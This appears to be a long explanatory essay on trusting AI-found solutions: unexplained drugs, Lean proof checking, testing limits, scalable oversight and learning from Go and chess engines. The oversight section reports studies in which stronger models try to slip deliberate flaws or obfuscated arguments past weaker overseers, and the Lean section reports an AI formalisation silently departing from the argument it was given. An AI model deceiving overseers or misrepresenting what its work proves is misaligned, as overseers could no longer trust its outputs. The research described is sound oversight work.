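Later work has made these searches faster and broader, but it also relies on simulation. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) takes up an idea from Krenn and colleagues, who had hoped that neural networks could replace their slow simulator. In *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026), Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues used machine learning to choose the length, orientation and internal settings of a network of fictional detectors. *ADAPT for Science* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents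 that optimises detectors at 100 frequencies between 20 and 5,000 Hz. Its sensitivity formula includes quantum noise and laser fluctuations but still omits thermal noise.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Regulators can approve a drug on trial evidence even if nobody knows how it works. In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain gives the example of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake and whose label says that its mechanism "is unknown". Drug companies have long tested new substances on animals, moved the promising ones into human trials, and left the explanation for later. Aspirin dates from 1897, and Zittrain dates the explanation of how it works to 1995.

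For some purposes, a randomised trial can replace an explanation of how a drug works. The trial assigns patients at random to the drug or a placebo. If the groups are large enough and the treated patients do clearly better, the drug is probably the reason, whatever it does inside the body. Trials also catch drugs that should work in theory but do not. Researchers have proposed various proteins as drug targets for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs, but according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, those targets had failed to lead to effective treatments.

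But when a drug is approved without an explanation of how it works, chemists have less to go on when they look for a better one. The explanation of aspirin, for example, suggested new approaches to pain relief. Without an explanation, it is also harder to predict which drugs will be dangerous together. Trials can't cover every combination, because a hundred drugs form 4,950 pairs and two hundred form 19,900, and some patients take three or more. Zittrain says that in practice people discover these interactions after a drug reaches the market and "bad things start happening". Some drugs then have to be withdrawn.

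### A drug that AI helped find

Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for pulmonary fibrosis, the protein TNIK, and to design a drug, rentosertib, to act on it. TNIK had no previous link to the disease. The company took about eighteen months to get from the target to a candidate drug, at a reported cost of about $150,000. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that both figures come from the industry itself.

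*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the drug in 71 patients in China, which followed a safety trial in 78 healthy people. The patients received a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for twelve weeks, and the researchers measured how much air each could breathe out after a full breath. Patients on 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on the placebo lost 20.3, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

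That is promising, but each group had only about eighteen people. The 95% confidence intervals run from a gain of 10.9 to a gain of 185.9 millilitres for the drug, and from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6 millilitres for the placebo. These ranges overlap, so the true benefit could be much smaller than the averages suggest. Results on quality of life were largely inconclusive. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists rare side effects including liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

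Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in a larger trial had received a dose. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and follow them for a year, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

Rentosertib's mechanism is better understood than modafinil's. It blocks the protein TNIK, which should stop the signals that cause scarring, and chemists can describe where the molecule attaches. So a drug that AI helped find may have an ordinary explanation. Rentosertib still needs the large trial, because drugs with plausible mechanisms have often failed against this disease.

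### When does a missing explanation cause harm?

People take on what Zittrain calls *intellectual debt* when they use answers before anyone understands them. This can be worthwhile, since a patient would be foolish to refuse a life-saving drug just because nobody knows how it works. Sometimes people find an explanation quickly, and sometimes they never do. Zittrain expects machine learning to spread this way of working from drugs to many other fields. The cases above support his three main worries to different degrees.

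One problem with unexplained designs is that people cannot predict how something will behave in unusual conditions if they don't know why it works. Thompson's circuit is an example. Attackers can make the problem worse by looking for conditions that would rarely arise by chance. Zittrain describes how MIT students changed a photograph of a cat in ways no person would notice, and Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole with complete confidence.

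But people can foresee some of a design's failures without fully explaining how it works. Thompson knew that temperature affects electronics, and Krenn and colleagues knew to check the detectors for thermal noise. They needed a list of the conditions that might matter. General knowledge of a field can supply much of that list, though it is least likely to help when a design works by an unfamiliar effect.

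Zittrain also worries about what happens when many unexplained systems interact. He describes a used biology book that two sellers offered on Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller automatically set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its price at about 127% of the first's, so both prices rose by roughly 27% each round. This is a strange example of intellectual debt because each rule is easy to explain, but nobody had looked at how the two would combine. Similarly, knowing how two drugs work separately helps to predict what they do together but does not guarantee a correct prediction. Explaining the individual parts would therefore solve only some of this problem.

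He still worries that companies may be satisfied with answers and never look for explanations. Krenn and colleagues explained several of their detectors and published the whole collection for others to study, but they are academics who want other physicists to use their ideas. A company that profits from a secret design has less reason to let outsiders work out why it succeeds.

A missing explanation seems to do little harm when people can test a design in the conditions where they will use it, notice when it fails, and stop using it. A radio filter meets all three requirements. Modafinil mostly does, since a patient who reacts badly can stop taking it, although trials are too small to reveal very rare harms. The risk is greater when people build a design into many larger systems before its failures become apparent. Zittrain compares this to asbestos, which resisted heat well but was already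 in a great many buildings by the time people took its effects on the lungs seriously.

Zittrain proposes keeping a record of where people rely on answers that nobody can explain, so that researchers know which explanations to look for first. He also suggests giving academics access to the data and algorithms behind widely used systems. Medicine already has a small record of this kind, because a doctor can read on modafinil's label that its mechanism is unknown, but a phone buyer has no easy way to find out whether anyone can explain the design of the phone's antenna.

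## Can a solution be relied on if nobody understands it?

People who use a solution they don't understand need another reason to trust it. A computer can check a proof step by step, engineers can test a device many times, and a second AI system can look for mistakes in the work of the first. Each of these methods misses different mistakes.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians turned to computer checking partly because human referees could not fully check some proofs. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with long calculations. After years of review, referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to check it by computer, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013,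 is one of the programs that can check proofs.

Like most programming languages, Lean gives each piece of data a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and reports an error if a program puts text where a number belongs. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a piece of data of that type. For example, to prove that a number is even, you supply a whole number that is half of it. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even is then a small program that takes the halves of any two even numbers, adds them, and shows that the result is half of the two numbers' sum.

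A typical check goes like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean, usually with definitions from a shared library called Mathlib.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, mostly as short commands such as "simplify this equation".
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete program that includes every logical step.
4. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* works out the type of that program using fixed rules.
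5. If the type matches the theorem, Lean accepts the proof.

The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. If an AI system writes nonsense in the second step, the kernel should reject it in the fourth. The kernel checks a proof of ten million lines as strictly as one of ten lines, though it takes longer.

### What people still have to trust

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Experts can read the kernel because it is small, and other people can write separate checkers, as they did for the Riemann and VP versus VNP proofs. Such checks are more important for machine-made proofs, because an AI system that tries millions of variations until one passes might stumble on a bug that no human author would have found, just as the search for gravitational-wave detector designs found weaknesses in its simulator.

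People also have to trust the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib uses three standard ones. An author can add more, or type "sorry" to skip a step, but both are easy to detect because Lean can list everything a theorem depends on.

The statement of the theorem is harder to check. Someone has to read it, along with the definitions it uses, and look for any difference between what it says and what was intended.

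*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to this. Let *n* be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, let *r* be 1/(*n* + 1), and draw the seemingly trivial conclusion that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. No such *n* exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and zero. But Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, so the code sets *n* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean accepts the equation. Every step is valid, but a reader could wrongly conclude that *n* exists.

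Such gaps can affect whole projects. In spring 2026 Meta claimed that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified items and about 500,000 lines of code. Lean users soon objected. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised, but Jack McCarthy, who looked through them, said none were accurate. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the AI had succeeded only with material already in Mathlib.

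Even when the formal statement is accurate, people may care more about a different question. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses an outside force, which the official prize problem allows. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* notes that many mathematicians would rather know whether a fluid can blow up without one, which the proof does not answer. Woit similarly complains that OpenAI proved only a weak form of Yang–Mills existence. Rerunning Lean can't resolve either issue.

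### When the code and the paper disagree

When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". OpenAI seems to require Lean formalisation before releasing some work. According to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, its models had written a Yang–Mills proof by 9 September, but the company waited to release it until the formalisation was finished on 16 October.

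On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, released a study of whether the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof followed the argument in OpenAI's paper. They matched particular results in the paper to the closest theorems in the code and compared their assumptions and conclusions.

The clearest mismatch is at Lemma 8.6, which concerns undoing a derivative. Take a smooth function *F* on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and suppose that its average is zero. The lemma finds the function whose rate of change in a certain direction is *F*, written *N*⁻¹*F*, and limits how large that function and its derivatives can be. If ‖*G*‖ᵣ is the largest size reached by *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *r*, the two versions are:

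- Paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* × ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean code: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* × ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

*C* and *K* are constants that do not depend on *F*. The code proves a weaker result than the paper because it needs *m* + 5 derivatives of *F* to control the first *m* derivatives of the answer, while the paper uses only *m* + 4.

The difference comes from the method. Both versions break *F* into waves and add up their contributions, which must shrink fast enough at high frequencies for the total to be finite. Undoing the derivative makes high-frequency waves larger, so *F* needs extra derivatives to compensate. In the paper, the contributions shrink as the inverse cube of the frequency, which is enough on a two-dimensional surface. In the code, they shrink as the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative.

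This may well be harmless, because *F* has derivatives of every order, but Lean did not confirm Lemma 8.6 as printed.

Another, more fundamental mismatch is at equation (10.19), where the code's argument differs substantially from the paper's and uses different inequalities. The equation limits the contribution of the pressure, as part of an argument that two solutions to the same fluid problem must be identical. The paper's limit depends on the local size of the difference between the two solutions. The code's limit also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and the paper's limit can't be derived from it.

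Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about both passages, it described the mismatch each time in a little over three minutes.

Bastounis and colleagues think mismatches like these arise from how AI systems formalise proofs. The system writes code, tries it in Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards following the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system has to depart from it to succeed. The researchers tested this on a simple theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and asked it to put the proof into Lean. It returned a correct proof, which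 Lean accepted. A user who looked only at the result could have concluded that the false proof was sound.

In the study, Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes OpenAI's theorem, and they explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen said much the same in the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova, the company confirmed the discrepancy.

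OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and two valid proofs would be better than one. But it means nobody has formally checked the proof people are trying to read. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, treats peer review, an independent mathematical argument and acceptance by Lean as "different facts".

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no AI system could translate every mathematical text faithfully. Some definitions, like that of *n* above, make sense only if a certain equation has no solution, and no program can settle every question of that kind. They show that the general problem is harder than the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no computer can always do this. But most papers don't depend on such definitions, and an imperfect translator that flagged doubtful passages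 would still be useful. The more immediate difficulty is length. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and few people will compare that with a written proof.

A correct theorem can also come with a wrong account of why it is true. Early reports traced OpenAI's proof to the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. According to IT之家, several groups of experts reading the proof had told Scientific American by mid-October that it increasingly appeared to take a different route. One of the experts, Gonzalo Cao-Labora, suggested that OpenAI may have published without understanding what its model had done.

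### How much does a clean test record prove?

Most solutions outside mathematics have no formal statement to prove, so people test them. If a device passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*.

To see why, suppose the device fails with probability *p* each time. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *n* is large, this chance is 5% if *p* is very close to 3/*n*. Any higher failure rate would make a clean record less than 5% likely.

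After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that very dangerous failures would take an impractical amount of testing to show to be rare enough. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/*n* rule, a single system would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing. Engineers avoid some of this testing by understanding the system. For example, they can show that a failure would require two separate parts to break at once and then test each part on its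 own, which is much harder to do with an opaque design.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and there are several ways this can go wrong.

Testing can miss failures that occur only in rare conditions. A flood barrier's controller could work perfectly on 3,000 ordinary days, or about eight years, and still fail in every storm of a kind that comes once in fifty years. Its failure rate would be about one day in 18,000, well within the bound, but every failure would come on a day when the city needed the barrier.

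Trials without failures don't limit how often a solution could fail under untested conditions, such as the temperatures that disrupted Thompson's circuit. Using a solution can also change the conditions it operates in. A trading strategy that made money in every trial may stop working once many firms adopt it.

Testing can miss harm that takes years to appear. Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women from the 1940s. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in daughters exposed in the womb. A trial that followed mothers only until they gave birth would have recorded no such cases, however many women it included.

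When engineers choose from many designs based on test results, they may pick one that was merely lucky. AI makes this problem worse because it can produce a huge number of candidates. Suppose a system generates 1,000 designs that each fail 0.1% of the time, and engineers put each through 3,000 trials. About fifty will pass every trial by luck. If the engineers choose one of those fifty, its clean record is weak evidence that it is reliable. They should test the chosen design again in new trials.

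Finally, the rule covers how often something fails, but people also care whether failures happen together. If a million households use the same controller, one unusual signal could make every controller fail on the same afternoon.

### Can a weaker judge check a stronger system?

Some answers are too informal to check in Lean and too consequential to test by trial and error. For example, a government might ask a superhuman system whether a new pathogen could cause a pandemic and get back a thousand pages of analysis. Researchers hope other AI systems can help people judge such answers.

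In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a human judge, with training that rewards the winner. If one system hides a false step in a long argument, the other can point to it, and the judge has to examine only that step. With perfect debaters, a judge could in theory settle problems believed to be far harder than those in NP.

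Experiments with real models have had mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan, John Hughes, Dan Valentine and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. However, the debaters could quote the story, and a well-chosen quotation can settle a question about a text but not a problem in physics. Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel, János Kramár and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

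In the 2025 study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested harder cases by asking people to judge disputed factual claims, including claims about COVID-19. Some of the judges began with mistaken beliefs. People were up to about 10% more accurate after watching two AI systems debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser.

Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. For *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, they had models of different strengths play four games in which one model tries to get something past another. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should score about 91%. They then used the results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work, with each one checking a slightly stronger model. When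 the final system was 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Estimated success of the best chain of overseers |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate flaw in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated war game | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for larger gaps. They are extrapolated from simple games in which the stronger model tries to win by deception, so they may be too low for a system that makes honest mistakes. But they give little reason to assume that each generation of AI can safely be used to check the next.

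Another approach trains a system to give answers that a weaker one can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen, Harri Edwards and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on primary-school maths problems. A large model, the prover, wrote correct solutions to convince a small one, the verifier. The prover also practised writing wrong solutions that looked right, and the verifier learned to catch them. As training went on, people with limited time got better at checking the correct solutions. When the researchers trained the prover only to be correct, its solutions became harder for people to follow. That may partly explain why so many of the autumn's proofs are hard to read, although the companies have not published how they trained those models.

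The prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when it was trained only for correctness. People may have to choose between the most capable system and one whose work they can check.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a related method for harder mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a verifier on proofs marked by experts, then used it to grade the work of a prover. An early verifier could give the right mark while reporting flaws that didn't exist, so the researchers added a check on whether the reported flaws were real. The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a mathematics exam for university students. However, the verifier learned from proofs that human experts could mark, and there may be no experts who can mark a superhuman proof.

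Debate has a similar weakness. A dishonest debater can build an argument from so many plausible steps that an honest opponent knows the argument is wrong but can't find the error. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The researchers prove that an honest debater can then win without vastly more computing power than its opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. It is unclear how often real arguments meet that condition.

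All these methods assume that the judge can eventually recognise a good point, and that the AI systems involved do not share a blind spot. The researchers could measure success in the experiments because they already knew the right answers. They will not be able to check success this way when only a superhuman system can answer the question.

Two of the 2026 cases above suggest when AI checking helps. Meta used mostly other AI systems to check that its textbook translations were faithful, and they missed errors that Lean users quickly noticed. GPT-6 Astra did better with the Navier–Stokes code, but it had a narrower task. Bastounis and colleagues pointed it to a passage, and it replied with page numbers and lines of code that they could look up. An AI critic seems more useful when it points to a mistake that people can confirm than when it only reports that everything is fine.

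### Guarantees about the physical world

Some researchers want to extend mathematical proof beyond mathematics. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. This requires three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
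- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that people will accept;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

An insulin pump, for example, could run on an opaque program. The world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might limit the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to one in a million per day. Nobody would need to understand the program, because a computer could check the proof that the program meets the specification. Unlike a test, the proof could cover every situation in the model, including ones that have never occurred.

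The obvious objection to relying on a proof is that its model of the world might be wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can model most of the world accurately enough for the proof to apply to it. To prove that a strand of DNA is harmless, for example, you would need to predict its effects on the human body, which biologists are nowhere near being able to do. Social effects are even harder to predict because people change their behaviour in response to the system. It can also be hard to specify what to prove, because although it is easy to set a limit on blood sugar, there is no agreed formula for harm to a society.

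Supporters of guaranteed safety can answer part of this. A model does not have to be exact if it allows for uncertainty. If doctors know only that a patient's response to insulin lies within a certain range, the proof can cover the whole range. Engineers can also monitor the pump and switch to a simple backup when readings stray from the model's predictions. But a model that allows for everything that might happen will rule out most useful actions, and allowing for uncertainty does not cover effects that its designers never thought of.

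The objection seems to rule out any general guarantee that a superhuman system will do no harm, but it is much weaker against narrow guarantees, such as a proof that a controller never opens two valves at once. AI could make narrow guarantees more common, since systems that formalise mathematics can also write proofs about software.

### Matching the method to the solution

Formal checking works best when people can write down exactly what they want. Testing works best when failures appear quickly and do little damage. AI critics are most useful for long arguments in which someone can confirm a specific mistake. Many solutions need more than one method. For example, a chip maker can use a proof to show that a circuit's logic is correct, but must still test whether the chip works when it gets hot.

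| Type of solution | Most suitable method | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of an exact theorem | Formal checking | The theorem may not mean what people think, and the written proof may differ |
| Program with an exact requirement | Formal checking and testing | The requirement may leave something out |
| Device with a narrow job | Testing across its full working range | It may wear out or meet unexpected conditions |
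| Drug or new material | Trials, then years of monitoring | Harm may be rare or slow to appear |
| Long analysis in ordinary language | Criticism by several AI systems, with people confirming the errors | The judges may miss an error, or the systems may share a blind spot |

None of these methods works well for a plan to reorganise an electricity market or a health service. Nobody can run thousands of independent trials on a country, economists do not agree on a model, and the judges of a debate may want different outcomes. A government could try the plan in one region first and keep the old system ready to restore, but it would learn only about the effects that appeared there during the trial.

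## Can people learn to understand what machines find?

When a machine gives an answer that nobody understands, people may work it out later, or they may never do so. The best evidence on which is more likely comes from Go and chess, where computers overtook people years ago and professional players have a strong incentive to learn from them.

A player can feel that they understand an engine's move without being able to use the idea behind it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) revives a stricter test from the AI researcher Donald Michie, who called machine learning "ultra-strong" if the machine can teach people what it has learned and measurably improve their own performance. By this test, a player who understands the engine's idea should be able to apply it in new positions.

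### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked whether professionals played better afterwards. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

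They scored each move with KataGo, another program that plays better than any person. KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. The score, called the Decision Quality Index, is:

100 − (% chance of winning after KataGo's move − % chance of winning after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's gives 52%, the human scores 97.

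The quality of professional Go play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. Players also started to depart from known sequences of moves earlier. Before AlphaGo, the first move to depart from a known sequence scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, these new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

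Shin and colleagues found several signs that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. Human moves improved even among the roughly 60% that differed from KataGo's choice. By move 21, about 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved. Players replied better, too, when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves and a memorised sequence would no longer help.

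Professionals therefore seem to have learned something general. The programs reached all of them at about the same time, so there is no group without them to compare against, but it is hard to think of another cause for such a sudden change after six decades with little change. The data can't show whether the players could explain their better moves or had only developed a better feel for the game.

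### Teaching chess grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network nevertheless contains many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

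AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, *v* · *z*, for how strongly the concept is present. They took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one, and looked for weights that satisfied this condition at every step *t*:

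*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred line) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(worse line)

Many sets of weights can satisfy the inequality, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set most weights to zero and keep the concept simple. For concepts that a good plan avoids, they reversed the inequality.

This produced a large number of candidates, and the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- *Teachability.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished one in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and checked whether it improved on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
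- *Novelty.* They tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both filters. The researchers then tested some of those that passed on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Without being told what the concepts were, each grandmaster tried puzzles based on three or four of them, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

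| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The changes are calculated from the puzzle counts. The paper prints 16 and 6 for the last two players.) Together, the four players went from solving 25% of the puzzles to 47%. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

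In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still stand better. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

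The experiment was small and had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier, or that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The results also apply only to concepts that a weaker network could learn. The discarded candidates were not necessarily too hard for people, since many were probably useless or applied to a single position. The study suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts that are new to them, but it doesn't show how many.

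### Passing ideas on and putting them into words

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether ordinary people, rather than world champions, could learn a machine's strategy and pass it on. They paid 1,155 people to choose ten moves through a network of links, each of which added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses in order to reach links worth 400 points each. People rarely try this, but a learning program found it within minutes.

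The researchers arranged players into groups with five "generations" of eight, each learning from the one before. Fifteen groups had three machine players in the first generation, and fifteen had only people. In the groups without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy. In nine of the fifteen groups with machines, at least one person in every later generation used it. About 30–50% of the people in the groups that started with machines could describe the strategy in writing.

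Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery lasts among people if it is hard for them to find, easy enough to learn, and clearly better than what they already do. Their case was favourable because anyone can state the strategy in a sentence. They contrast the strategy with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which biologists use as a tool but which has not yet given them new intuitions.

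Many machine strategies are hard to put into words. The former world chess champion Viswanathan Anand said in a recent interview that players can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why". Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had AI models describe an engine's plans for 100 puzzles, then had AI models play the puzzles using the descriptions. The descriptions helped, but usually less than a list of the engine's moves and replies. Labels such as "fork" or "king safety" helped little on their own, because a player cannot work out from them what to do.

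*AI Finds A Way* (2026) is more hopeful about learning from superhuman systems, because AI models can now explain their moves in English. But the explanations may be poor. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked eight AI models why one chess move was better than another. The models had to give each reason as a property that a computer could check, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". The researchers then tested each property on three groups of new positions: those where the better move's advantage had lasted, those that followed the worse move, and those where a player had made the better move but later lost the advantage. A property's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

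The models' average scores ranged from 3% to 17%, while tossing a coin for each position would average about 35%. The measure is harsh, since a property that fails on one group scores zero even if it does well on the others. But the models did badly mainly because they pointed to superficial details that stayed the same when the advantage disappeared. Press and Golubev then had the models build collections of general chess ideas by checking which were more common in winning positions than in losing ones. When the models drew explanations from these collections, their scores rose to between 17% and 30%. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations about 60% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 71%, so they may have had no preference.

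A fluent explanation can therefore be almost useless. As a remedy, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach its concepts in conversation, with examples and quizzes that reveal what the learner has missed. Researchers would then check whether the learner could recognise the concept in new cases, which is close to Michie's test.

### Must some solutions stay incomprehensible?

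Everything people have learned from Go and chess programs so far could be the easy part. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that some decisions of a superintelligence will always be beyond people. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two claims. "Unexplainability" means that for some decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. "Incomprehensibility" means that for some decisions, no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation. He repeats both claims in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). His main argument has roughly these premises:

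1. A completely accurate explanation includes everything that affected the decision.
2. Some decisions depend on so much information that nobody can shorten the explanation without leaving something out.
3. An ideal explanation is a proof that the decision is correct, and proofs can be arbitrarily long and complex.
4. Human memory, attention and intelligence are limited.
5. A superintelligence will make some decisions whose accurate explanations exceed those limits.

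He illustrates premise 1 with a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. If the bank explains the decision with the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that might have changed the result. If it lists all hundred with their weights, the applicant learns nothing useful.

This is a reasonable worry about mortgages, because the applicant wants to know how the network reached its decision. But people can understand a proof or a design without knowing how the network found it. In Yampolskiy's own example under premise 3, a chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in twelve moves. That fully explains the move without describing the program's network.

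Premise 2 rests on a counting argument. There are 2ᴺ strings of *N* binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. The argument is correct, but it doesn't show that useful solutions are among the strings that can't be shortened. An explanation can also be good even if it leaves out a great deal, as the short account of the four-colour proof's strategy does.

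Premise 4 is clearly true of people working alone. Yampolskiy supports it by noting that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. He also predicts a barrier to understanding any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. The IQ argument is weak because IQ tests compare people with one another and do not measure the hardest idea a person could learn with years of help.

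He also argues from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If decisions are like mathematical statements and explanations are like proofs, he says, some decisions have no explanation. But this limit applies to machines as well as people, so it does not show that a machine could understand something that people can't. The limit also doesn't apply when an AI system has supplied a proof, as in the autumn's mathematics, because the statement is then provable.

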